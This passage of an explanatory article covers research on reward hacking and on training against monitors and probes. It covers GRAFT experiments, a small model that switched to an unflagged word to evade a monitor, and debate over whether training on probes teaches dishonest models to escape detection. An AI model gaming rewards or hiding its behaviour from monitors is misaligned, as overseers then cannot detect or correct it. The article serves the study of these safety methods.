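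In one of the smaller experiments, the cheat that the monitor missed differed only trivially from the ones it caught. A model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as what colour a banana is. It earned 1 point for the right answer and 0.1 extra for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged the first three words but not "indeed". When training penalised flagged answers, the model consistently added "indeed". GRAFT avoided this in all six environments of this kind, although in these environments the researchers also gave the retain set some training with the penalty.

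They also tried a version on a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions, then gave the model 99 new tasks and explicitly told it to cheat. It never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Ward and colleagues point out that refusing an explicit instruction is not always desirable. Without the instruction, most methods produced little cheating and the comparison was unclear. The researchers ran each method only once.

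GRAFT can fail if the model starts cheating on every attempt, because it then has no honest successes to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget set and be lost when it is removed. If an undetected cheat has little in common with the detected ones, it earns full reward and updates the retain set like any honest attempt. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties backfire, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice.

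The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules that checked the model's output. A probe could replace them, which would use internal states in training without making them part of the reward, but Ward and colleagues did not test this. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related attempt that prepared the removable part using directions in a model's activations instead of labelled cheats. It suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods that had labels suppressed nearly all of it.

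### Research, and use by frontier laboratories

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should find out which of these methods work. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already accept this for a model's behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why internal states must be different. Some goals may even be easier to specify in terms of internal states, such as getting a model to act for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching.

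Nanda also argues that a detector doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. Training usually finds the easiest way to earn more reward, so the detector only has to be harder to evade than the wanted behaviour is to learn. The detector can therefore be much less robust if honest work often succeeds, but it has to be extremely robust if honest work almost never does.

He is more worried about methods that keep refitting the probe, say every 100 steps. Researchers can probably fit a new probe to a model after it has trained against one fixed probe, but training against a long series of them may leave it with representations that no probe can easily read. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes refitting the probe at every step, with the training algorithm accounting for how each change to the model would change the new probe. Shifting a representation would then not be enough to defeat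 the probe, but the commenter concedes that the model might still encode the distinction in a form too complicated for a simple probe.

The strongest argument against using these methods on frontier models is that developers need an independent check. One commenter on Nanda's essay explains that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still inspect the stages before it, first the written reasoning and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no earlier stage left to inspect.

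A hypothetical example shows what developers could lose by training on the probe. Suppose that of 100 training runs, 60 would produce an honest model, 30 a dishonest model that the probe would catch, and 10 a dishonest model that it would miss. If developers use the probe only for testing, they can discard the 30 it catches, which leaves 10 dishonest models among 70, or about 14%. If they train on the probe and this makes 20 of the 30 honest but teaches the other 10 to escape detection, all 100 models pass and 20% of them are dishonest. Training on the probe would have to make at least 26 of the 30 honest to be the better choice. This comparison assumes that a company would be willing to discard 30 expensive models.

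Nanda answers that the check may not be very useful yet. He knows of no lie detector he trusts, and he considers companies' use of interpretability to audit their models experimental. Goodfire proposes keeping some tools for training and others for testing. Probes that need little compute could run during training, and slower, more thorough methods could examine the finished model. The July review likewise recommends that developers keep some measures unrelated to anything they trained on. But Goodfire admits that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so a model that learned to defeat one might defeat several.

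The same commenter also expects AI companies to adopt any method that appears to stop reward hacking unless somebody has already shown that it hides the problem. The commenter thinks a method should instead have to be shown not to hide the problem before companies adopt it. Nanda doubts that companies will adopt such methods soon, because changing the software that trains frontier models is difficult and mistakes are expensive. Another commenter replies that adding a probe to the reward would take "at most a few days".
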